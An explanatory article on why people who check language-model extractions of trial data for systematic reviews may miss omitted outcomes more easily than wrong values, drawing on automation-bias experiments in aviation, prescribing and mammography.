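# Missing Items and Wrong Values: Errors of Omission and Commission When People Check Machine-Extracted Study Data

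## Extracting data from studies, checking the result, and the two kinds of error

To produce a systematic review, researchers set a research question and the criteria that a study must meet, write both into a protocol, search for every study that qualifies and bring the findings together. They fix the methods in advance to minimize bias, as Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Introduction*, the first chapter of the handbook of Cochrane, a global network that produces such reviews. A review often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol. Reviews inform health guidelines, including the World Health Organization's guidelines on breastfeeding and malaria, which drew on dozens of Cochrane reviews.

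Many reviews include a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies into one estimate, usually a weighted average in which more precise results count for more. Before anyone can pool the results, someone has to copy them out of the papers, a step called data extraction. Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, describe it as turning the contents of articles and reports into a structured, standard record of each study.

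### What the form holds

In an invented trial of a drug for preventing migraine, researchers give the drug to 150 adults and a placebo to another 150. Their paper reports four outcomes at week 12: migraine days per month, pain severity, days of painkiller use per month and a quality-of-life score. For each outcome it gives six numbers, which are the number of people analysed, the mean and the standard deviation in each group. One subgroup analysis repeats the migraine-day result for people with chronic migraine. A table in the online supplement counts five adverse events in each group. The review needs all of these data.

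The extraction form for such a trial first covers its design (how the researchers assigned people to groups and how long they followed them) and its participants, then the treatments, outcomes and results. *Collecting data*, another chapter of the Cochrane handbook (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024), splits an outcome into five elements to record: the domain (here, migraine frequency), the instrument (a daily diary), the metric (days per month at the end, or the change since the start), the method of aggregation (a mean and standard deviation, or the share of people who improved) and the timing. Two trials can both report "migraine frequency" but differ on most of the other four elements.

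If the reviewers plan a subgroup analysis, the form also needs fields for the same results in each subgroup. Adverse events need their own fields because trials collect them in different ways. Some researchers ask every participant the same questions, while others wait for participants to report problems, which tends to produce lower counts. Some papers list only events that affected at least 5% of participants.

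Li, Higgins and Deeks also advise reviewers to collect results only for the outcomes in the protocol, while watching for unexpected serious harms. An item therefore counts as missing only if the study reports it, the review needs it, and the extraction leaves it out. If the migraine paper had also reported cholesterol levels, leaving them off the form would not be an error.

### How a model fills it and a person checks it

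A language model produces text in response to written instructions, called the prompt. For extraction, the prompt is roughly an empty form with notes. Kharawala, Jindal and colleagues (2026), who work at the consultancy Bridge Medical Consulting, give an example prompt with *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* The prompt lists each variable with a definition and a permitted format, and asks for a table with one row per treatment. The model receives the prompt and the study and returns the completed table.

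A person, the checker, then compares the table with the study. In that evaluation's time records, extracting one paper by hand took three hours. With the model, the same paper took ten minutes of machine time, 15 minutes of preparation and formatting, and 45 minutes of human checking. The time saved depends on the checker not repeating the three-hour extraction.

Cochrane has published a position statement that calls for human oversight of AI in reviews. Its March 2026 guidance sets apart a category of uses that require human verification, according to Knowledgespeak's *Cochrane selects Laser AI and Nested Knowledge for evidence synthesis platform study* (2026).

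Cochrane's older and stricter standard for outcome data is dual independent extraction, in which two people extract data from the same study separately, then compare forms and settle the differences. If one person misses a quality-of-life score that the other records, the comparison reveals the omission. When a model extracts and a person checks, there is only one form, and the checker can compare it only with the study itself.

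A checker can compare the form and the study in either direction. In a form-to-paper check, the checker starts from each filled field and looks for support for it in the study. In a paper-to-form check, the checker goes through the study and looks for each relevant result on the form.

Suppose the migraine form has a repeating block for outcomes, and the model adds one block for each outcome it finds. It returns three blocks containing eighteen numbers, one of which is wrong. The form gives mean painkiller use in the placebo group as 7.9 days, which is the paper's figure for week 4, instead of the week 12 figure of 6.9. The quality-of-life score and the subgroup have no blocks, and the adverse events field is filled in as "not reported".

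### The machine's faults and the checker's errors

All four faults exist before anyone opens the file. Errors the checker then makes are separate, but the two are easy to confuse because "omission" can describe either a fault in the extracted data or an error by the checker.

The standard definitions of the human errors come from research on automated aids. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on simulated flight and similar tasks, Skitka defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it, and a commission error as following the aid's directive without verifying it or despite contrary evidence. In data extraction, a checker makes an omission error by never noticing that the quality-of-life score is missing, and a commission error by accepting the machine's incorrect value of 7.9.

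Both kinds of error involve failing to notice something. An error is one of commission if the machine presented the faulty item to the person and one of omission if it didn't, whether or not the person acted. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had medical students use a simulated prescribing system that was designed to fail, either by raising no alert for a dangerous prescription (a false negative) or by raising one for a safe medicine (a false positive). A student who left out the safe medicine because of the false alert had made a commission error, even though the mistake was not prescribing.

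Lyell and colleagues decided how the software would fail and measured how the students responded. They separately counted mistakes that the students introduced themselves, mostly in transcription. A person checking extracted data can also introduce mistakes, for instance by "correcting" a figure that was right. Such a mistake is neither an omission nor a commission error, because it does not result from a machine failure.

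An omission reaches the published review only if the model leaves an item out and the checker fails to restore it. A test showing that a model leaves out a third of the outcomes measures only how often the first happens, and an experiment on inattentive checkers measures only the second.

### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well the machine extracts data. Recall, or completeness, is the share of the needed items in the study that the machine extracts correctly. Precision is the share of the extracted items that are correct.

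The review needs 40 individual numbers from the migraine trial. The four outcomes give 24, the subgroup 6 and the adverse-event table 10 (five events in two groups). The form holds 18 numbers, of which 17 are right.

Recall = 17 / 40 = 42.5%

Precision = 17 / 18 = 94.4%

A person who looked only at the form would find it nearly perfect. This example exaggerates the gap between precision and recall for clarity, but the gap has the same direction in real tests. In *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026) found high precision and poor recall in every model they tested on extracting data for meta-analysis.

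A checker who compares every number on the form with the paper, and makes no mistakes, corrects the 7.9 to 6.9. Precision rises to 100%, but recall rises only from 42.5% to 45%, because 22 of the 40 numbers were never on the form. If the checker also follows up the words "not reported" and copies the table from the supplement, recall reaches 28 of 40, or 70%. To find the last 12 numbers, for the quality-of-life score and the subgroup, someone has to start from the paper rather than the form.

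These percentages depend a lot on what we count. If we count whole results instead of individual numbers, the study has six (four outcomes, one subgroup and one adverse-event table). The form contains three of them, two without errors, so recall is 33% and precision is 67%. If we count numbers but include ten easy descriptive fields, such as the country and the trial's registration number, all extracted correctly, recall rises to 27 of 50, or 54%, but the meta-analysis has no more data it can use.

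Published studies also use related measures with similar names. Kharawala and colleagues define completeness as the extent to which the model extracted data for all relevant variables, and accuracy as the proportion of matches between the model's data and data that people had extracted. On the migraine form, completeness in this sense would be 18 of 40, since the wrong number still counts as extracted. Scores also depend on the reference set. If the people who built it had also missed the subgroup, a model that left it out would not score any lower.

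Recall takes more work to measure than precision, because precision requires checking only the items on the form, while recall requires a full list of what the paper contains, which means reading all of it. Schmidt and colleagues reviewed 117 publications on automated extraction and found that the reporting of quantitative results, particularly recall, got worse as language models entered the field. Only 30 of the 117 worked from full texts. The rest used titles and abstracts, which would not include an adverse-event table from a supplement.

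### The false "not reported"

The entry for adverse events is harder to classify than the other three faults. Ten numbers that the review needs are missing from the form, and recall falls exactly as it would if the field did not exist. But the machine filled the field with "not reported", which is false, so a checker who accepts it makes a commission error by the definitions above. The classification also affects the machine's precision, which drops from 94% to 89% (17 of 19) if the entry counts as a nineteenth item.

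A checker who works from the form to the paper will reach the "not reported" entry because it is written on the form, but will never reach the missing quality-of-life block. Checking "not reported" takes more work than checking a number. The checker can find "6.9" in one cell of one table, but has to search the whole paper, including the supplement, to confirm that adverse events were not reported. A single adverse-event table anywhere would show that the entry is wrong. A hurried checker may look in the results section, find nothing there and agree.

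The entry can also be correct for the file but wrong for the study. If the team gave the model only the main article, the table was never in its input. Li, Higgins and Deeks treat the study, with all its reports, as the unit of interest, so by their standard the entry is false whether the model or the team caused the error. They also recommend that forms offer "not reported" as an explicit option instead of allowing blanks. This is sensible because a blank is ambiguous, but it also lets a model that misses an item state wrongly that the study did not report it. They warn that when a trial report does not mention adverse events, reviewers should usually assume that the events went unreported, and should not conclude that none occurred. An analyst who read the migraine form's "not reported" as zero would therefore introduce a second error.

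Models do sometimes miss information that a paper contains. In *Evaluating generative AI for qualitative data extraction in community-based fisheries management literature*, human reviewers put 11 questions to each of 33 papers and judged for all 363 pairs whether the paper held relevant information. GPT-4 Turbo, a model now several generations old, agreed with them on 63%. In 21% it found nothing where the reviewers had found something, and in 15% it gave an answer where they had found none. Elicit, a commercial research tool, returned an answer for all but one of the 363 pairs. It therefore made almost no false "not reported" entries, but it also answered in the 27% of cases where the reviewers found nothing to report. A tool that leaves fewer fields empty tends to make fewer errors of omission and more errors of commission.

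### Kinds of missing and wrong items

The supplement to the evaluation by Kharawala and colleagues lists four kinds of completeness error and four kinds of accuracy error. The table below uses these categories and adds invented values, which their list for extraction lacks. Where the migraine form has no error of a given kind, the table gives a hypothetical example for that form.

| Kind | What went wrong | Example |
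|---|---|---|
| Missing outcome | The form has no trace of an outcome in the paper | The quality-of-life score |
| Missing subgroup | The overall result is there, the subgroup's is not | Migraine days in chronic migraine |
| Missing element | One needed fact is absent from a filled entry | The number of people analysed on placebo |
| Missing part of an element | A value lacks something that belongs to it | A difference in means without its confidence interval |
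| Wrong number | A slip in copying, or the wrong row or column | 4.2 for 2.4 |
| Wrong category | The form puts the study or group in the wrong class | "Open-label" for a blinded trial |
| Wrong unit | Right figure, wrong unit | Days per week for days per month |
| Misplaced value | Right figure, wrong group, time point or study | The week-4 mean in the week-12 field |
| Invented value | The paper contains no such figure | A standard deviation that nobody reported |

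These categories are not sharply separated. The 7.9 is a misplaced value, but it could equally be called a wrong number from the wrong column. The supplement's "missing data element" covers both a blank and a false "not reported", which a checker encounters in very different ways.

Some omissions are also easier to see than others. If the form has a field for the confidence interval, a mean extracted without one leaves a visible blank, but an outcome missing from a form with repeating blocks leaves none. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3 on orthopaedic studies and found that most faults were partly correct entries that lacked a detail such as a range. The researchers thought a human checker could easily fill these in. That is plausible for missing details, but it is little evidence that a checker would catch an outcome with no entry.

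Researchers classify the same errors differently, which makes their percentages hard to compare. For example, a missing confidence interval might lower recall in one evaluation and be scored "partially correct" in another. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, counted incorrect, incomplete and missing extractions separately and found averages of 13.4%, 5.3% and 7.9%, so incorrect extractions were about as common as the other two combined. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* distinguishes answers that lack some information, answers that lack all of it and false answers, and reports more false answers when the source study had not reported the item.

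### The claim to be tested

The claim is that people who check a machine's extraction catch most of the wrong values on the form but tend to miss the outcomes, subgroups and adverse events that the machine never recorded.

The term "automation bias" came to the study of systematic reviews from research on cockpits and clinical software. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots and used the term for what happens when people let a machine's output replace their own search for and weighing of information. Their account covers both omission and commission errors, so the claim that checkers are good at catching one kind and bad at catching the other does not follow from the definition and needs its own evidence.

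## Why a missing item may be harder to notice than a wrong one

Researchers first studied automation bias in aviation, and later looked for it in clinical software, hiring and other work in which people act on a machine's advice. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the definition by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, which attributes both omission and commission errors to people using the machine's cues as a mental shortcut instead of searching carefully.

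If the same habit causes both errors, the claim that checkers notice missing items less easily than wrong ones needs a further assumption that something about checking makes people look again for wrong items but not for missing ones.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, a 2026 commentary on a test of extraction models, Macnamara defines the bias more narrowly, as favouring an automated system's information over a human expert's even when the system is less accurate. This definition fits the wrong 7.9 on the migraine form well but fits the missing quality-of-life score poorly, because the form contains no information about that score to favour.

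### Attention and the difficulty of checking

In this literature, complacency means that people who monitor a machine detect its faults less well than people who do the same job by hand. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. They also conclude that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

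According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is ending. A checker on the fortieth paper of a review, using a model that has been right on almost every field, meets at least the first condition. If inattention is the cause, checking should get worse as models get better. But a tired checker would let through wrong values as well as missing ones, so this explanation does little to support the first half of the claim, that checkers catch most wrong values. It also suggests that telling checkers to be careful will not help much. Macnamara cites research in which people who felt more responsible for an outcome relied on an algorithm more, which is a problem for guidance based on the reviewer's final responsibility.

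Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, examined 40 studies, six of them from health care, and found automation bias even when people did a single task. Many human factors researchers had held that it appears only when people do several things at once. The single tasks were typically diagnostic and had high verification complexity, meaning that it was hard to check whether the machine was right. The pattern is suggestive at best, because few of the 40 studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

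If people rely on a machine more when its output is harder to check (greater verification complexity), and if a missing item is harder to check for than a wrong one, checkers should make more omission errors than commission errors.

The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues is evidence against this account. Longer patient scenarios, with seventeen pieces of information instead of six, produced no more automation bias than short ones. The result may not carry over to extraction, where looking for an unrecorded outcome is a different kind of search from looking up a number. In the longer scenarios, the students had more medicines to check, but they could check each one the same way, in a drug reference that opened from the ordering screen.

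### What the checker has to go on

A filled field gives the checker a label, a value and, in many tools, a link to the passage. The checker knows what to look for and roughly where, and can stop on finding it. If the form for a migraine trial has no entry for the quality-of-life score, the checker has none of these cues. To rule out a missing outcome, the checker has to read the list of measures in the methods, every results table and the whole supplement.

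Aids that speed up checking can widen this difference. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people judge AI-extracted answers using the full article, three retrieved passages or a model-written explanation. A search formula chose the passages by matching words in the answer and its field name, so it has no words to match if a form has neither an answer nor a field for an outcome. People checked answers faster with the passages. The paper also cites earlier work in which people who used retrieved passages were faster than people who searched full texts but missed more of the key information. The 2026 experiment planted only wrong answers, so it did not test how well people notice missing ones.

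A value on the form can also mislead the checker. Someone who searches the migraine PDF for 7.9 will find it in the right table and row, but under week 4. Lyell and colleagues describe a "looking but not seeing" effect from earlier studies, in which people consulted all the information they needed to catch the machine's error and still accepted it. A quick search therefore works better against an invented value, which appears nowhere in the paper, than against a misplaced one.

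The difference in effort is large even on cautious assumptions. The table below gives a rough estimate of the effort for one trial, using invented figures. The trial's form is longer than the migraine one and has 40 filled fields.

| Step | Assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Form-to-paper check | 40 fields at 45 seconds each | 30 minutes |
| Paper-to-form check: article | 8,000 words at 200 words a minute | 40 minutes |
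| Paper-to-form check: supplement | 25 pages at a minute each | 25 minutes |
| Paper-to-form check: comparing each result with the form | | 15 minutes |

The first check settles 40 questions in half an hour, while the second takes 80 minutes and may find nothing. Kharawala and colleagues recorded that the model cut the work on a paper from 180 minutes to 70. Another 80 minutes of reading would reduce that saving from 110 minutes to 30. Papers vary a great deal, though. Macnamara cites human extraction times ranging from under one hour to more than 6.5 hours per article.

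Checkers also get feedback only on wrong values. Correcting one teaches them that the model makes such mistakes, but if they overlook a missing outcome, the form looks clean and they trust the model more.

### Noticing absence

People and animals learn more easily from the presence of something than from its absence, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. In the classic experiments, pigeons saw a lit key that sometimes had a black dot on it. When the dot signalled food, the birds learned to peck at the right times. When food came only with the plain key, they learned much more slowly, and in many such experiments animals showed little or no learning.

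Tufts University's *Concepts* describes a classroom version in which students see pairs of number displays, choose one from each pair and find out at once whether they chose correctly. With the same pairs, most students work out the rule within ten trials when the correct display is the one with a certain element, but almost nobody works it out within 20 when the correct display is the one without it. In *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature*, McCann, Dykeman and colleagues (1986) found a difference in the same direction with adults and cards of letters. People solved the task in fewer trials when the correct card was the one with a matching pair of letters than when it was the one without.

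These experiments differ considerably from data extraction. The students had to discover a rule, whereas a checker already knows the rule that the form should hold every result the review needs.

Experiments on visual search are closer to the task of checking a form. People find a circle with a line through it equally fast however many plain circles surround it. When they look for one plain circle among circles with lines, they have to search through the display, so each added circle slows them down, but they do find it. On a form where one result out of twelve lacks its confidence interval, this would mean a slower check rather than a failed one. An outcome with no entry is harder to notice because going through the entries one by one never brings the checker to it.

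The checker may also stop too soon. Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" for the tendency to miss a second abnormality after finding a first. By analogy, a checker who has caught the 7.9 may feel that the check is complete, though the early error could instead make the checker more suspicious. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a related habit in which clinicians accept a system's guidance and stop looking for confirming evidence. This effect is reportedly strongest when the system calls a case normal, and the closest equivalent on an extraction form is "not reported".

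Macnamara also suggests that checkers may overestimate how much they have searched. Her abstract calls this the illusion of exploratory depth, but the body of the commentary uses Messeri and Crockett's term, the "illusion of exploratory breadth". People with this illusion believe that they have explored the full problem space when they have explored only the narrower part that the AI presented. In her example, a model extracts data from the main PDF alone, while a careful analyst would also read the supplementary materials, follow links to data and preregistrations, and compare the article with a preprint or dissertation. An analyst who has the model's output may assume that someone or something has already covered all of this.

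If Macnamara is right, a paper-to-form check is not enough when the checker reads only the file that the model received. A checker could read every page of the migraine article and still miss the adverse-event table in the supplement. Macnamara proposes the illusion as a subject for research and reports no measurements of it.

### How far the cockpit comparison holds

In a flight simulation, a pilot makes an omission error by missing a problem that the automated aid didn't flag, and the time to notice it is limited. A published trial doesn't change, so if one checker misses a quality-of-life table that the extraction left out, a second person can still find it later. This weakens the prediction that missing items are harder to notice in one respect, because the task itself doesn't force the checker to hurry. Deadlines and a pile of sixty papers still can, though, and the paper's permanence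 helps only if somebody goes back to it.

A cockpit aid or a prescribing alert exists to report problems, so a user can reasonably take its silence to mean that there are none. But a form with three outcome blocks does not guarantee that the paper has only three outcomes. The checker makes an omission error by treating the form as a complete list, which an experienced reviewer may know not to do. Some reviewers will distrust the model altogether and do their own search. Macnamara also discusses this opposite tendency and calls it algorithmic aversion.

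The checker's prior knowledge matters at least as much. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists to judge a model's answers to questions about papers the scientists had written themselves. The scientists first commented freely, then worked through a checklist of error types. Before seeing the checklist, all ten pointed out incomplete answers and incorrect ones, but only one to three noticed each specific kind of invented content, such as made-up citation details or numbers. Many more found the faulty citations once the checklist asked about them.

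This is close to the reverse of the claim. It is also a best case for noticing omissions, because scientists know what is in their own papers. The scientists worried that readers who had not read a paper closely would not know when an answer had left out an important part of it. Someone who checks extracted data is usually between these two groups, because they know the field and the protocol but are seeing the paper for the first time.

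Reviewers may not need inside knowledge of the source to notice omissions, either. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a study of how language models check clinical notes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as planted objective errors. They attribute the models' difficulty with omissions to the question "is anything missing?", which gives a model nothing to check, unlike a list of specific facts. The same reasoning should apply to a person checking a form.

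### Fixed fields and visible blanks

A review team usually knows which outcomes it wants because the protocol lists them. Suppose the migraine form had a permanent block for each planned outcome and subgroup, instead of blocks that the model adds as it finds results. The quality-of-life and chronic-migraine blocks would then be on the screen, either empty or marked "not reported". Together with the adverse-event field, they would account for all 22 missing numbers, and the checker would have three specific things to search for by name. At five minutes each, the searches would take 15 minutes instead of 80.

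The drawback is that the checker can now make a commission error instead, by accepting a false "not reported" in one of these blocks without searching the files. If clinicians really relax most when a machine calls a case normal, some checkers will make this error.

Fixed fields also cover only what the team foresaw, so they leave no blank for an unexpected serious harm. If the migraine trial had used two quality-of-life questionnaires and the model recorded only one, the block would be full and look complete. The table's layout can also hide an omission. The example prompt from Kharawala and colleagues lists the variables and asks for one row per treatment, so a missed variable leaves an empty cell, but a missed treatment group leaves no row.

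## Experiments on people who rely on a computer's prompts or drafts

Theory leaves open whether people miss more of what a machine left out or more of what it got wrong. Researchers can measure this by deliberately making a machine fail to flag some real problems and give wrong information about others, then counting how often people go along with each kind of failure. A control group that does the same task without the machine shows how many of those mistakes people make anyway.

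Few experiments have all of these parts. Lyell and colleagues, introducing their study of electronic prescribing, report that earlier studies of computer-aided mammogram reading found omission errors, while studies of heart tracings, clinical questions and drug choice found commission errors. Comparing results across such different tasks would reveal little, so the most useful experiments plant both kinds of failure in the same task.

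### Simulated flight

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published such an experiment in 1999, and Skitka describes it in detail in her report to NASA. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), it was the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed one button whenever a gauge entered its red zone and another whenever their plane passed a marker on a map.

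Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and the map were always right. Each student faced 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six. Commission errors were therefore more common than omission errors, which goes against the claim about checkers. Skitka gives no control figure for commission errors because students without the aid had no instructions to follow, so the whole 65% counts as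 an effect of the aid.

The discussion in her report gives the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, which would mean that they missed 35%. The totals support a miss rate of 41%. On average, aided students got 83.03 of the 88 ordinary events right and 88.67 of all 100, which leaves 5.64 correct responses for the 12 planted failures. Missing 2.44 of the six unannounced events leaves 3.56 correct responses, and following 3.92 of the six wrong instructions leaves 2.08, for a total of 5.64.

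The control figure of 3% probably makes the unaided students look better than they were, because Skitka counted an omission error only when a student made no response at all. Pressing the wrong button after noticing an event was not counted as an omission. On the 88 ordinary events, where only the correct response counted, unaided students scored 82% and aided students 94%. Even with its planted failures, the aid raised the overall number of correct responses from 83.68 to 88.67.

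On average, the students estimated that the aid was right between 81% and 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time. Those who believed that it made their responses more accurate, or that it let them off-load responsibility, made more errors of both kinds. Both beliefs correlated with omission errors at 0.44, and with commission errors at 0.59 and 0.66 respectively. Correlations among 39 students cannot establish that the beliefs caused the errors, but they are consistent with one habit producing both kinds.

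In the next experiment in the same report, all 144 students had the aid. Forty-eight worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. In each pair, the co-pilot shared the job of watching the screen while solving multiplication problems. Out of six opportunities for each kind of error, they averaged 1.85 omission errors (31%) and 3.25 commission errors (54%). Pairs did no better than individuals, and printing the word "Verify" beside each instruction did not help. The pairs shared one screen and one aid, so the experiment did not test dual independent extraction.

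Skitka also varied the training. In the ordinary training, students learned that they could check the aid's instructions. A second group learned that they must check them, and a third learned about both kinds of error and how to avoid them, including by watching the gauges when the aid announced nothing. The third group averaged 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training and 3.31 in the second group. Omission errors did not change. Of all the flight results, this one comes closest to supporting the claim, because the warning reduced only commission errors. But the students made fewer than two omission errors on average, so the warning had less room to reduce them.

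Professional pilots also followed false instructions. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Before the flights, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although they later wrote on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The article also cites a study by other researchers in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

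Mosier and colleagues also tested pilots in simulated flights. They found that when pilots described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. If checkers do the same, a checker's sincere statement that a value matched the paper is weaker evidence than it seems.

Mosier and colleagues made the pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, which conflicts with the research on felt responsibility that Macnamara cites. This finding came from a post hoc analysis, so pilots who are careful for other reasons may also be more likely to feel accountable.

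All of these experiments differ from data extraction in their timing. In Skitka's simulation, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds in the red zone, so a student who looked away for too long lost the chance to respond. The students also had to steer throughout.

### Prescribing with faulty alerts

The prescribing experiment put people under much less time pressure. Each of the 120 medical students prescribed for nine invented patients, three with correct alerts, three with faulty alerts and three with no alerts. Lyell and colleagues randomly assigned the patients to these three conditions. Each case listed three or eight medicines to prescribe, and one of them was clearly dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated the danger as potentially lethal in one case, serious in five and significant in three.

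In the faulty condition, the system raised no alert for the dangerous medicine and a false alert for a safe one, so students could make both an omission error and a commission error in each case. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always double-check with the drug reference. For the cases without alerts, they told the students that nothing was checking for errors and advised them to use the reference.

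The students failed to catch the dangerous medicine in 49.1% of cases without alerts and in 77.8% with faulty alerts. They left out the safe medicine in 7.4% of cases without alerts and in 64.3% when a false alert warned against it.

Which error looks worse depends on how we compare them. With faulty alerts, omission errors were more frequent, at 77.8% against 64.3%. But the increase over the control was twice as large for commission errors:

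Rise in omission errors = 77.8 − 49.1 = 28.7 percentage points

Rise in commission errors = 64.3 − 7.4 = 56.9 percentage points

The increases have different ceilings, however. Students without alerts already missed about half the dangerous medicines, so omission errors could rise by at most 50.9 points, while commission errors could rise by 92.6. We can allow for this by asking what share of the correct responses disappeared when the alerts failed:

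Lost catches of dangerous medicines = 28.7 / 50.9 = 56%

Lost prescriptions of safe medicines = 56.9 / 92.6 = 61%

By this measure, the two failures did almost equal damage. The absolute rate is the right figure for a review team estimating how many errors will remain in its data. The increase matters more for deciding whether the machine caused the errors, since people who miss half the problems unaided would have missed many of them anyway.

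Correct alerts also prevented errors, cutting the rate of missed dangerous medicines from 49.1% to 8.3%. If the students' behaviour depended only on the alerts they saw, they would miss 8.3*p* + 77.8(1 − *p*) percent of the dangerous medicines with a system that alerted correctly in a share *p* of cases. This is less than 49.1% whenever *p* is above 41%, so even a very unreliable system would reduce omission errors overall. It would not reduce commission errors, because correct alerts made no significant difference to them (5.3% against 7.4%) and false alerts made them much more frequent.

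These figures apply to extraction less directly than the names of the errors suggest. The dangerous medicine was always on the student's list, so a student who looked up every medicine would have reached it, just as a checker who compares every field with the paper reaches a wrong value. The missing quality-of-life score in the migraine example is not on any list the checker works through. The 77.8% is therefore closer to a rate for overlooking something visible that the machine had not flagged, and it gives little idea of how often people notice that an entry is absent.

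The false alerts also differ from a wrong value in that they interrupted the student, who then had to remove the medicine or give a reason for overriding the alert. Someone checking an extraction form can accept a wrong value by moving on to the next field. It is unclear whether this would produce more or fewer commission errors than an alert. A student under pressure to respond to a warning may obey it, but the warning also draws attention to the medicine.

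Lyell and colleagues also interrupted some students with a dose calculation in the middle of a case. The interruptions did not significantly affect either type of error, which weighs against the idea that people rely on machines mainly because they are overloaded. The students were not experienced prescribers. Their average age was 24, and only seven of the 120 had training in electronic prescribing.

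Of the students' 1,049 prescribing errors, 314 had nothing to do with the planted failures, and most of these were transcription slips. The students made 137 of the 314 in cases without alerts, 86 in cases with correct alerts and 91 in cases with faulty alerts. People who copy data by hand also make such mistakes, so a fair test of machine extraction would compare a person checking the machine with a person working alone, and count every kind of error for both.

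### Mammograms with computer marks

Computer-aided detection software marks places on a mammogram that might be cancer, and a human reader decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The reader's job is similar to checking an extraction because the film contains all the evidence, the marks show only what the software found, and the reader is responsible for finding anything else.

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) began with data from a British trial in which 50 readers had judged 180 cases both with and without the software's marks. The marks had no significant effect on average accuracy. Only about 16 of the cases were cancers that the software had missed, too few to show how readers respond to its failures. The researchers therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases with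 30 cancers, of which the software had missed 20. It had left nine of these unmarked and marked only the wrong places on the other 11.

Twenty readers judged this set with the marks and called back only 52% of the women with cancer. The rate was low enough that the researchers suspected the cases were unusually hard, so they had 19 other readers judge the same films without the marks.

The table gives the percentage of correct decisions, which means calling back a woman with cancer and not calling back a healthy one.

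| Cases | With marks | Without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers with a correct mark | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no mark | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with false marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, with no mark | 94% | 88% |

The cases were hard. Readers without the computer's marks missed more than half of the cancers it had failed to mark, and the marks led readers to miss even more. After six experienced readers looked at the films again, knowing the answers, the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. With those six cancers excluded, readers with marks caught 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without marks.

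Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they designed the second study in response to the first. Radiologists made up 12 of the 20 readers with marks and six of the 19 without, so a lack of qualified readers is unlikely to explain the lower score of the group with marks. All of the readers with marks and most of those without had taken part in the original trial.

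The false marks on healthy films did not produce commission errors. Readers who saw the marks wrongly called back 8% of the women with healthy films, and readers without marks 13%, a difference that was not significant. In the flight simulator, by contrast, students followed most of the wrong instructions.

A likely reason is that the readers had learned from the original trial to treat unmarked films as probably healthy. In each of that trial's three sets of 60 cases, 29 to 34 healthy films carried false marks and only 6 to 11 carried none, so a mark was weak evidence of cancer. The absence of marks was more informative, because each set held only one or two unmarked cancers. The readers' rule was reasonable for those sets but no longer held in the new one, where nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers.

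An extraction model with high precision and poor recall has the opposite record. The values it fills in are usually right, but the items it leaves blank are often in the paper. A checker who learned from this record would trust the filled fields and suspect the blank ones, which would protect against omission errors and encourage commission errors, the opposite of the claim. But the checker can learn this only by finding out about the missed items, and checking the filled fields doesn't reveal them.

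The mammogram readers were slow to notice that the software had become less useful. Only ten of the 20 returned the questionnaire about the new set. Four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, although the number it missed per set had risen from about five to 20. Five thought the marks were more useful than in the original trial because fewer of them were distracting.

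Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed cancers. Readers may have paid less attention to films without marks and stopped searching too early. Or they may have seen something suspicious but decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. The researchers found some support for the second explanation in the original trial. Readers who were unsure about a healthy case without the marks tended to move closer to the correct decision, not calling the woman back, when they saw the same case with the marks. No such shift appeared for cancers.

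The second explanation matters for data extraction because it means that reading the paper may not be enough. A checker could come across the quality-of-life table in the migraine trial, see that the model has not recorded it, and conclude that the protocol did not ask for it. The mammogram readers were told to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the software's output, yet readers with marks did worse on the cancers that the software had missed.

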